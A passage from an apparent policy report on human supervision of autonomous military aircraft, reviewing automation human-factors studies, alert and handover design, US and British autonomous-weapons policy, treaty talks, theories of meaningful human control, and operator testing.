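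In Endsley and Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, which the researchers then made fail. Poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss came mainly from switching from working out an answer to passively receiving one.

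Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation by having 30 students eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, simulated failures gave the student full manual control for a minute at a time. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen and asked what was happening. Students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped carry out the plan, and with fewer when the computer also helped generate the plans.

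*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), a study with 30 participants, found that automating the execution of a task helped in normal operation but harmed recovery after the automation failed. Designers therefore cannot choose how to divide work between the operator and the automation only by how well the division works in normal operation.

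A National Academies presentation on a review of many such experiments (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) also reports that situation awareness fell as the degree of automation rose, partly because people looked less at the process. It is less clear how well the detailed predictions apply to real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that models based on levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want researchers to move away from artificial tasks.

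Nor does the conundrum mean that unreliable automation is safer. If the automation fails *F* times and the supervisor fails to correct a share *m* of those failures, the number of uncorrected failures is

*U = F × m*.

Automation is dangerous in the middle range of reliability, where people stop watching it closely but it still fails too often to be left unsupervised. Suppose the automation fails 100 times in 10,000 flight hours and the supervisor misses 20% of the failures, leaving 20 uncorrected. An improved version fails only 50 times in the same period, but the supervisor now watches less closely and misses half, leaving 25. A version that fails ten times leaves at most ten uncorrected, even if the supervisor misses them all.

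### Four quiet hours in a simulator

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) studied what operators do when they have very little to do. Hart's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), which Cummings supervised, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Thirty-nine people took part, in groups of three, and 30 produced usable data. They were 19 to 32 years old, and 43% had military experience.

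Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours, searching for targets, tracking them and approving attacks on hostile ones. Only one target appeared each hour, and a vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map. The software prompted each participant to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants could use their phones and the internet, read books, eat snacks and talk to one another.

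The required work took an average of 1.87% of the four-hour session, or about four and a half minutes. Participants found extra things to do and spent 11.4% of their time, about 27 minutes, working with the system. Video recordings showed that they concentrated on the display 34% of the time, divided their attention 22% of the time and were distracted 44% of the time. Their concentration declined over the session.

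People who interacted more with the system found targets and destroyed hostile ones faster, but they interfered with the automatic tracking. Each additional percentage point of time spent using the system was associated with a drop of about 0.64 points in the share of time that targets were tracked. An operator who intervenes out of boredom can therefore make good automation perform worse.

The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of it but scored only 1% lower, because he regularly switched back to the display. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* inferred that distractions may help operators stay alert. The evidence for that is weak, because the researchers did not control who was distracted. Across all participants, those who concentrated more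 tended to perform better, although a relationship that strong would arise by chance about one time in 18.

Regular switching may also have worked because the simulated mission was slow. An operator who looks at the display every five minutes notices a random event two and a half minutes late on average, and up to five. That delay matters little if a vehicle takes an hour to cross the map, but it is far too long for an aircraft about to cross a border. How often the operator should look depends on how quickly the aircraft can get into trouble.

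The results also complicate the choice of operators. Frequent video-game players were worse at destroying hostile targets, perhaps because they were used to more stimulation. According to MIT News, conscientiousness was common among the top performers, but Cummings warned that conscientious people might hesitate to fire.

### Fatigue and long shifts

Predator crews worked shifts of up to 12 hours, three times as long as the simulator session, according to MIT News. Lawrence Spinetta, a former Predator squadron commander, said a crew might have to watch one suspected hiding place for days, weeks or months. Wohleber and colleagues conclude, citing work by Tvaryanas and others, that such monotonous missions leave operators tired, bored and easily distracted.

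Boredom and fatigue need different remedies. A more interesting task may relieve boredom, but it cannot replace lost sleep. Shorter shifts reduce the time each person must stay alert but require more handovers. Replacing two 12-hour shifts with six four-hour shifts raises the number of handovers from two to six a day. If each incoming crew spends 30 minutes building a picture of the mission, the time spent on this rises from one hour a day to three. Commanders could instead rotate people between watching and other work within a shift, if whoever takes over the watching gets a proper briefing.

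### Delegating through plays

A play is a named set of instructions, like a play in American football. An order such as "search this valley" could set the aircraft's routes, spacing and sensors, and the operator would need to change only the details that matter. Endsley places playbook control between programming an aircraft's actions and giving it only a goal.

Plays save the time it takes to enter separate commands and give the operator a familiar pattern to compare with what the aircraft are doing. Because the operator still chooses the plan, plays fit the finding that people did best when they planned and the computer helped with execution. Software can then check the chosen plan for problems. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Endsley's office produced when she was the service's chief scientist, says that aids which criticise a person's plan work much better than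 aids which recommend one.

The OFFSET exercise described in the last section provides some evidence that plays help outside the simulator. Its commanders seldom showed overload, but the researchers did not compare them with commanders who had no plays.

Plays fail when none fits the situation. The operator may choose the closest one and overlook an unwanted part of it, such as a climb into another aircraft's airspace. If a play fails partway through, the operator may struggle to take over the steps the software was handling.

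### Automation that adjusts to workload

Adaptive automation takes over some tasks when the operator is busy and returns them when the workload falls. It can also give the operator more to do in quiet periods. The operator may decide when to switch, or software may decide based on the operator's performance or signs of strain.

David Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, examined this second use in an experiment that combined several levels of automation with different schedules of manual control. The idea is that someone who has recently controlled a task will be better at monitoring it. But the case for adaptive automation depends on whether it really reduces workload at busy times. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* warns that indiscriminate automation can harm performance if it only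 replaces the operator's work with a more diffuse kind.

Measuring workload is difficult, as the OFFSET researchers found. A faulty estimate could return a task to an operator who is already overloaded.

Even when the workload estimate is correct, software that uses it to reassign tasks can switch them back and forth repeatedly. Suppose the software takes over route planning when workload exceeds 60 on a 100-point scale and returns it when workload falls below 60. Taking over may reduce workload to 55, so the software returns the task, which raises workload above 60 again. Designers can prevent this by having the software take over at 70 and return the task only below 40, but the operator must always know who is planning the route. *Autonomous Horizons* generally leaves the choice to the operator, and allows automatic takeovers only in limited cases, such as when time is very short or someone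 is about to die.

### Displays that show intent and confidence

According to Endsley, a display should show what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. A map could show an aircraft's planned path, label a turn "avoiding radar", and mark where the aircraft will go if nobody intervenes. The operator can then spot an unwanted turn before it happens and doesn't have to work out the reason from a row of status lights.

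Displaying the system's confidence helps operators match their trust to its reliability. *Autonomous Horizons* warns that overtrust leads to complacency and undertrust leads people to resist useful automation. The right amount of trust depends on the task and the conditions. If a tracker is right 99% of the time over open sea but 70% over a town, operators should rely on it less over the town, and an overall figure of 90% would mislead them in both places.

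A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate. When software reports 90% confidence in each of 100 identifications, about ten should be wrong. If 30 are wrong, the displayed figure can lead operators to trust the software too much. Trust also depends on recent experience. People lose it quickly after a failure and regain it slowly, so an operator who has just seen a false warning may ignore a later one that is correct.

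Endsley used her design principles to evaluate a Tesla, which ties them to everyday use but does not show that they help someone supervise aircraft. Displays can also become so crowded that the operator misses the important item. A more serious problem arises when a system has incorrect information about its own state. An autopilot that has the wrong weight for its aircraft, as in the YFQ-42A crash, may predict a safe climb and display it with no sign of uncertainty.

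### Alerts ranked by time left

With an alert, the operator can find a problem without checking each aircraft in turn. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing lights confuse people, and the crew in the 2006 Arizona crash heard the same tone for every kind of warning. Ranking alerts by the time left to act is one way to show the operator where to look first.

Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to deal with each of three alerts. A low-fuel warning arrives first and allows 10 minutes, then a storm warning that allows 50 seconds, and last a border warning that allows 25. An operator who handles them in order of arrival would finish the border warning after 60 seconds, which is too late. If the operator starts with the alert that has the least time left, the border warning is finished after 20 seconds, the storm warning after 40 and the fuel warning after 60, all in time.

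This rule can fail badly when there is too much to do. If the three problems must be solved within 15, 25 and 45 seconds, an operator who starts with the most urgent finishes after 20, 40 and 60 seconds and misses every deadline. Skipping the first problem would leave enough time to solve the other two. The software should identify problems that the operator can no longer solve in time, and the aircraft should handle them automatically if it can. The ranking must also account for consequences, because losing a photograph in ten seconds is less serious than losing an aircraft in thirty.

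Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012), in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, tested whether periodic alerts would keep operators attentive in a simulator. Each participant completed two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The results suggested that alerts can help people who are distracted much of the time but may not suit those who can concentrate for long periods. The study did not test ranking by time left.

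Bainbridge thought that adding artificial failures to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system. Harmless test messages avoid that problem only if operators can still tell them from real warnings when they need to act.

### Rules for handing over control

Automation should not switch itself off and leave the operator with an aircraft in trouble. A handover rule specifies what state the aircraft must be in, what the operator must know and when responsibility passes. For example, the aircraft could level its wings, hold a safe altitude, and show the operator the fault and the aircraft's current settings. It would keep flying itself until the operator confirmed the takeover.

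The time available determines how much the operator can do. Bainbridge recommended automatic responses to failures that develop within a few seconds. For somewhat slower failures, well-practised manual actions can give the operator more time. If the process can safely wait several minutes, the operator can work out what is happening. Automation should also fail in an obvious way, because a gradual decline is easy to miss.

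The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System uses this kind of rule. According to *Autonomous Horizons*, it takes control at the last possible moment to keep the fighter from hitting the ground, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot with the wings level. The fighter is then out of immediate danger when the pilot resumes flying. The system is operational, but its pilot is aboard and was flying the aircraft moments earlier.

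A rule can still fail if the aircraft cannot hold a safe state, if the operator presses "accept" without reading the display, or if two people each think the other has control. Transfers between control stations have caused accidents when crews overlooked engine settings or pending commands. The receiving operator should therefore confirm the important settings before the old station gives up control. In an emergency, however, a long checklist can leave too little time for a safe transfer.

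### Practice at taking over

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a system generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. She also pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice in normal work.

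Practice has to match the operator's job. A Reaper pilot may need to steer by hand, but a CCA supervisor is more likely to have to recognise a bad plan, cancel it and choose a safe alternative. Practising manual flying would do little to improve those skills. Trainers also cannot simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

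Manual practice on a real aircraft adds risk, especially during landing or over a slow link. A simulator avoids that risk but may teach habits that do not transfer to real flights. A crew that always knows a failure is coming in training will also react faster than one surprised in the tenth hour of a shift. Bainbridge suggested hands-on practice in every shift but did not test the idea.

### One intervention, second by second

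Suppose an operator on the ground supervises four jets by satellite. One of them is flying at 250 metres per second when its software plans a detour around an enemy radar, straight towards a neutral border 30 km away. A level turn at twice the force of gravity has a radius of about 3.7 km, so the aircraft must start turning by that distance from the border. This leaves

*(30 − 3.7) ÷ 0.25 ≈ 105 seconds*.

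Without an alert, the operator checks each aircraft every 90 seconds and so notices the detour after 45 seconds on average. All the times here are illustrative.

| Step | Without the measures | With them | What saves the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the operator | 1 s | 1 s | Nothing here |
| Operator notices | 45 s | 5 s | Alert ranked by time left |
| Operator understands the detour | 35 s | 15 s | Display of the planned path and the reason for it |
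| Operator decides what to do | 15 s | 10 s | Practice |
| Operator enters the command | 20 s | 3 s | A play called "turn back and hold" |
| Command reaches the aircraft | 1 s | 1 s | Nothing here |
| Aircraft begins to turn | 2 s | 2 s | Nothing here |
| Total | 119 s | 37 s | |

Without the measures, the aircraft starts its turn 14 seconds late and crosses the border by about 3.5 km, whereas with them it has 68 seconds to spare. The turn away from the border takes another 23 seconds, and the aircraft then holds its position while the operator checks the new plan.

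With these average times, the alert, the display or the play would be enough on its own, though the play would leave only three seconds to spare, and practice alone would not be enough. But if the operator had looked at the aircraft just before the detour began, they would not look again for 90 seconds. The turn would then be 17 seconds late even with the display, play and practice combined, because only the alert removes that long wait.

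Adaptive automation could help by taking over routine work on the other three jets. An automatic turn at the border, followed by a proper handover, would remove the need for a quick human response. However, if the aircraft had the wrong position, both the alert and the automatic turn might fail. An independent source of position, such as a friendly radar, would protect against that better than another warning based on the same data.

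### What researchers have tested outside simulators

In the studies above, supervisors worked with periodic alerts and adaptive automation only in simulators or simpler laboratory tasks. Plays have had a field trial with small robots, and the F-16 has a system in service that recovers the aircraft automatically and then hands control back to the pilot. Neither shows how well a remote operator would rescue a large uninhabited aircraft.

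The CCA flights of 2025 and 2026 involved real aircraft, but public accounts mostly cover whether the aircraft followed orders and worked together. Reports on the F-22 test of October 2026 do not give the pilot's reaction time to an unexpected fault, or compare displays, alerts or handover rules. The test is evidence that a fighter pilot can direct such an aircraft, but not that the pilot could notice and correct a bad manoeuvre in time.

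## What law and military policy require of human control

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, and neither American nor British policy requires a person to approve every attack. Both governments rely on the general law of war and add their own rules for design, testing and command. Many governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, want a treaty with firmer limits.

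### The law of war

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the fullest statement of the law on attacks. It binds Britain but not the United States, which accepts many of the same principles. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also do what is feasible to verify the target, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

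None of these rules mentions a human in or on the loop. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* argues that the rules bind people, not weapons, so a weapon does not have to make legal judgments. On that view, a commander may use a weapon that selects its own targets if the commander can reasonably expect its attacks to be lawful. The ICRC agrees that the legal duties fall on people, but concludes that people must keep enough control to carry them out.

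The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to apply to an aircraft that is out of contact. If a bus stops beside the target, the aircraft's camera may record it without any person seeing it. A government could argue that nothing had become apparent to anyone able to act. A critic could reply that the commander gave up the means of finding out by sending the aircraft where its link was likely to fail. The Protocol does not explicitly settle this, which is one reason the debate has moved to policy and a possible treaty.

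### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the international talks on autonomous weapons, the US delegation called the term flexible because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

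The delegation preferred "judgment" to "control" because the two do not always go together. An operator who approves every strike by reflex, as in the first section, has control but uses little judgment, while a commander who decides where, when and why to launch a homing missile uses judgment without steering the missile. Under this standard, the important human decisions can all come before launch, so the directive does not require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy in 2023 and later co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias, told Breaking Defense that the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

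The directive defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. US policy therefore classes the human-on-the-loop weapons described in the first section as autonomous. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects either a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A model of aircraft does not qualify as a specific target group.

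Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, rank those an operator has selected and decide when to fire. General White said the CCA can carry out its employment sequence "within pilot-defined parameters". That would make it semi-autonomous if the pilot names the enemy flight and the software picks the moment to fire, but autonomous if the pilot names only a type of aircraft.

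| Weapon or use | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at an aircraft the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software times the shots against one enemy flight the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Aircraft attacks any fighter of a given model | Autonomous | Yes, unless a defensive exemption applies |
| Supervised system protects a crewed ship from a missile salvo | Autonomous | No |
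| Supervised system protects an uninhabited aircraft from equipment such as missiles | Autonomous | No |
| Aircraft selects and attacks people by itself | Autonomous | Yes |
| Unarmed reconnaissance aircraft | Outside the directive | No |

The exemption from senior review for crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft covers only local defence against attacks that are urgent or come in overwhelming numbers. The exemption for defending uninhabited vehicles omits those conditions. It is limited to "materiel" targets, broadly military equipment, which arguably include a crewed enemy fighter. On a literal reading, a supervised uninhabited jet could select and shoot down a crewed fighter in its own defence without senior review. The general duties of human judgment and legal review would still apply.

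The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both senior reviews, each time with a third official. Before development, they check, among other things, that the design allows human judgment, limits the duration and area of attacks, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they require demonstrations rather than plans, including proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

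These rules matter for the CCA's replaceable mission software. An update that let the software choose its own targets would create an autonomous weapon, and the aircraft would normally need a review it had not needed before. A weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Officials have to judge which changes are substantial, and a supplier that issues frequent small updates could change a weapon a great deal without any single update requiring a new review.

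Outsiders cannot easily check whether the review works. As Human Rights Watch noted, the Congressional Research Service found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through it. In January 2023 a defence official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. The services may have avoided building weapons that required review, they may have classified their weapons as semi-autonomous, or the reviews may have been secret.

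### The 2026 order to revise the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. No revised version appears to have become public by December, so the 2023 directive is still the latest public statement of the policy. The Pentagon may have revised it without telling the public, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

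NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes that doctrine. The doctrine predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This may accurately describe current practice, but it goes beyond what the 2023 directive requires.

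Much of the dispute over the update concerns what counts as a weapon. The 2023 directive covers only weapon systems, so a targeting program that merely passes recommendations to people might fall outside its rules. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest update.

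O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that a strike on a school beside a military base in Iran killed 175 people, most of them young girls. They also report technology scholar Kevin Baker's argument that the Pentagon's Maven targeting software relied on old information. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. If Baker is right, the fatal mistake was in a database, and a review of the missile alone would not have found it.

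Under a wider definition, however, senior officials could not examine every program that helps to choose a target as closely as they might examine a few missiles. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A workable compromise would be to review targeting software whenever its output goes to a weapon without a person independently checking the underlying evidence.

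The memorandum sets its own standard by requiring military AI to be "controllable". It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which resembles having a human on the loop. But the definition doesn't require the correction to come before the harm, so grounding a fleet after a wrong strike would count as corrective action.

The memorandum also directs agencies to prevent any company from disabling an AI system the armed forces depend on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* links this to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which was blacklisted by the Pentagon after refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A supplier able to stop a system would have an unusual form of human control from outside the chain of command, and the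 administration's position is that only the government should have that power.

### Congress and the new command

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment to the annual defence bill from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, who sought to write the 2023 directive into law. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to nine. The amendment still had to survive the full Senate, negotiations with the House and the president's decision whether to sign, so a designer would need to check the final act to know whether the amendment is binding.

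The amendment would turn the directive into law, which would stop the Pentagon from weakening it on its own. But the directive already permits weapons that attack without a person's approval, so O'Shaughnessy and Oyer may overstate the amendment's effect when they write that it would block the removal of people from the chain of decisions that leads to an attack. The committee's text would also require the Pentagon to record failures and near misses, and would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would make an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds mainly responsible for testing.

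The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ reported that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches people about the tenets was also short of staff, with only three of its ten posts filled. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only ten of more than 300, but it shows that a written principle may not reach the people who set a project's requirements.

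Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply uninhabited systems for all the services. He announced it on 30 September 2026 and said a four-star officer would lead it (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) cites a leaked memo under which the command is due to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

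The plan does not change what a weapon may do without a person, but it could make it less clear who is responsible for the weapon. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for design, legal review and operator training. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities". If the command develops weapons, a revised directive should specify which of those duties it takes over.

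### British policy

Britain's main instruction on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It turns five ethical principles from 2022 into duties for the people who develop, buy and use AI, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers to answer for them. The principle on responsibility calls for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life.

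The British defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits in advance. In practice this is close to the American position, although British officials speak more readily of control. Britain has also avoided the American argument over definitions by not adopting a definition of autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt one in 2023, but the government declined. Without a definition, developers can't escape the policy by relabelling a weapon, but outsiders have more difficulty telling how much human involvement a particular weapon needs.

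### The Red Cross and the treaty talks

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed treaty rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and restrict use to situations where civilians are not present. They would also require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

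Its reasons rest on how such weapons work. Once activated, the weapon attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target, so the user doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. The longer the weapon operates and the more the area changes, the less the user's original judgment applies to the actual attack.

Governments have discussed human control of weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines, but they did not agree on how much human control this requires.

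Before the November 2026 review conference, Austria, Brazil and five other governments proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, had said in 2024 that the decision over who lives and who dies should remain "in the hands of humans and not of machines". Brazil's ambassador complained at the end of the conference that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

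The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. In another 2018 paper, the US delegation had argued that autonomy can reduce civilian casualties by making weapons more accurate, and that states should encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. The delegation regards existing law as an adequate basis for judging new weapons. The accuracy argument is strongest for guidance that keeps a missile on a chosen target and weaker for software that chooses the target, because a missile can accurately hit the wrong object.

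The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before.

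That majority could not prevail in Geneva because the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel if they refused to join.

### Control, distributed control or command

Campaigners made "meaningful human control" a central phrase of the debate after 2013 but left its meaning open. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by setting two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to relevant facts about its surroundings. Under "tracing", at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the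 system can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a commander does not want to hit a missile launcher next to a crowded bus. A weapon tracks that reason if it holds fire when the bus arrives, but not if it recognises only launchers. The conditions do not require a person to press a button, and pressing one does not satisfy them if that person has no idea how the system works. The main difficulty is applying the conditions, because the commander, the designer and the public may have different reasons, and the theory gives no figure for how reliably the weapon must respond to them.

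Merel Ekelhof, a specialist in military law and technology, objects that the debate focuses too much on the operator. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she points out that armed forces spread control over a long process. Commanders set objectives, analysts study targets, lawyers advise and planners match weapons to targets before any pilot takes off. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud on a planned target may know less about it than the planners do. If meaningful control were judged only by what the pilot sees, an ordinary air strike might fail the test.

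Distributed control is a better description of how air forces work, but it can also hide an omission. If the analyst assumes that the pilot will look for civilians, and the pilot assumes that the analyst already has, neither does. Baker's account of the Iranian school strike suggests a failure of this kind.

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt proposes that commanders exercise authority through orders written in advance. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what doctors should do if they can no longer speak for themselves. An "advance control directive" would state what an autonomous system may do in situations too fast, or too long and slow, for a person to follow. The proposal develops the idea of prior control behind the lost-link plan. The medical comparison is limited because patients accept risks to themselves, whereas a commander would accept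 them on behalf of civilians who have no say.

### One aircraft, 30 minutes, an unreliable link

Suppose a commander authorises an uninhabited aircraft to attack mobile missile launchers in an area 20 km square for 30 minutes. The operator's link to the aircraft works 60% of the time, in unpredictable stretches. On average, the operator can watch and intervene for 18 minutes and is out of the loop for the other 12, but the aircraft may fire throughout.

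| Standard | Is this acceptable? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Possibly, after two senior reviews | A class of target makes the weapon autonomous, and this is an attack, not a defence |
| British policy | Possibly | Whether limits set in advance are enough involvement in this setting |
| ICRC proposal | No | Nobody can intervene during the gaps |
| Tracking and tracing | Only if the software responds to civilians nearby and someone understands its limits | Quality of the software and of the commander's knowledge |
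| Ekelhof's distributed control | Weak as it stands | Nobody has studied the individual launchers in advance |
| Devitt's advance orders | Possibly | Whether the order covers civilians, lost link and expiry |

Ekelhof does not set a threshold for sufficient human control, so her row applies her argument to this case. The word "planning" can obscure the fact that people here have examined only a target category and a map, whereas in a planned strike on a bridge they would have examined the bridge itself.

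The ICRC's limits on duration and scale also make sense in numbers. Suppose civilians come dangerously close to any given launcher on average once every *T* = 5 hours. With *n* launchers in the area and *t* hours of authority, the chance that this happens at least once is

*P = 1 − e^(−nt/T)*.

As an illustration, if the authority lasts half an hour, the chance that civilians come close is about 10% for one launcher and 63% for ten. Shortening the authority to ten minutes reduces the chance for ten launchers to 28%. An order that seems brief can therefore cover many changes that the commander never considered. These figures are not the chance that the aircraft hits civilians.

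If the aircraft fired only while the link worked, the operator could veto any attack that left enough time to do so. That would meet much of the ICRC's objection, but an enemy could then stop the attacks by jamming the link. Better recognition of civilians would help with tracking but would not satisfy the ICRC's demand for supervision.

### Who answers for a wrong attack

If a state's armed forces hit a school bus with an uninhabited aircraft, the state is responsible under international law whether or not a person approved the shot. Holding an individual criminally responsible is harder. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so an honest mistake may not be a crime even with a human in the loop. Commanders can be liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but software is not a subordinate that can commit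 a crime.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does, because the programmer may have disclosed the weapon's limits, the commander did not choose the particular target, and punishing the machine is pointless. The tracing condition answers this argument directly by forbidding the weapon's use unless someone understands it well enough to be held responsible. In the example, the commander could reasonably be held responsible for the area and the period, but not for an error rate that the developer concealed.

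The opposite danger is to blame the nearest person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they could barely influence. An operator with two seconds to veto would be easy to blame. Responsibility should depend on how much power a person had to prevent the error, so the time and information the operator had are also evidence of who should be held responsible.

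The 2026 memorandum does not specify who is accountable when an aircraft attacks the wrong target. It places accountability in the chain of command instead of with an outside regulator, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted, but its passage on accountability deals with free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties.

### Questions for any design

Whichever standard applies, a reviewer can ask a designer or commander the following questions about one type of attack at a time. The answers should name a role or give a number.

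| Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | A human is in the loop | The pilot chose this vehicle, or the commander chose this class, area and period |
| What did they know? | They saw the software's recommendation | They saw the picture, its age and the software's error rate in similar terrain |
| Who checked the target data, and when? | Intelligence staff maintain it | A named team confirmed the site's use on a stated date |
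| How long did they have? | Enough time on average | At least 20 seconds after delays, with the most requests expected at once |
| What happens if they say nothing or the link fails? | The crew monitor the aircraft | It holds fire, or it may attack only this target for another 60 seconds |
| What cancels the authority? | The commander can withdraw it | Expiry, leaving the area, losing track of the target or detecting civilians |
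| Who can change the software? | The supplier provides updates | A named official decides whether each change needs a new review |
| Who answers for an error? | The chain of command | Named people answer for the order, the target data, the software's fitness and the operator's training |

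## Testing whether the human is in charge

Engineers can calculate some of the numbers a reviewer asks for, such as link delay, but only tests can show how often a tired operator will approve a bad target. Testers have to give ordinary operators the real controls, make something go wrong without warning them, and record what they do.

### Five measurements

The most direct measure is the share of planted errors that operators catch. Testers mix wrong targets into the software's proposals, such as an ambulance labelled as a missile launcher, and count how many the operators reject in time. If they catch 40 out of 50, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. Ideally, errors should be as rare in the test as in service. But if one proposal in 500 is wrong, a test with 50 errors needs 25,000 proposals, compared with 1,000 if one in 20 is wrong. Most testers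 will have to use something like the one-in-20 rate and assume that operators would do somewhat worse in service.

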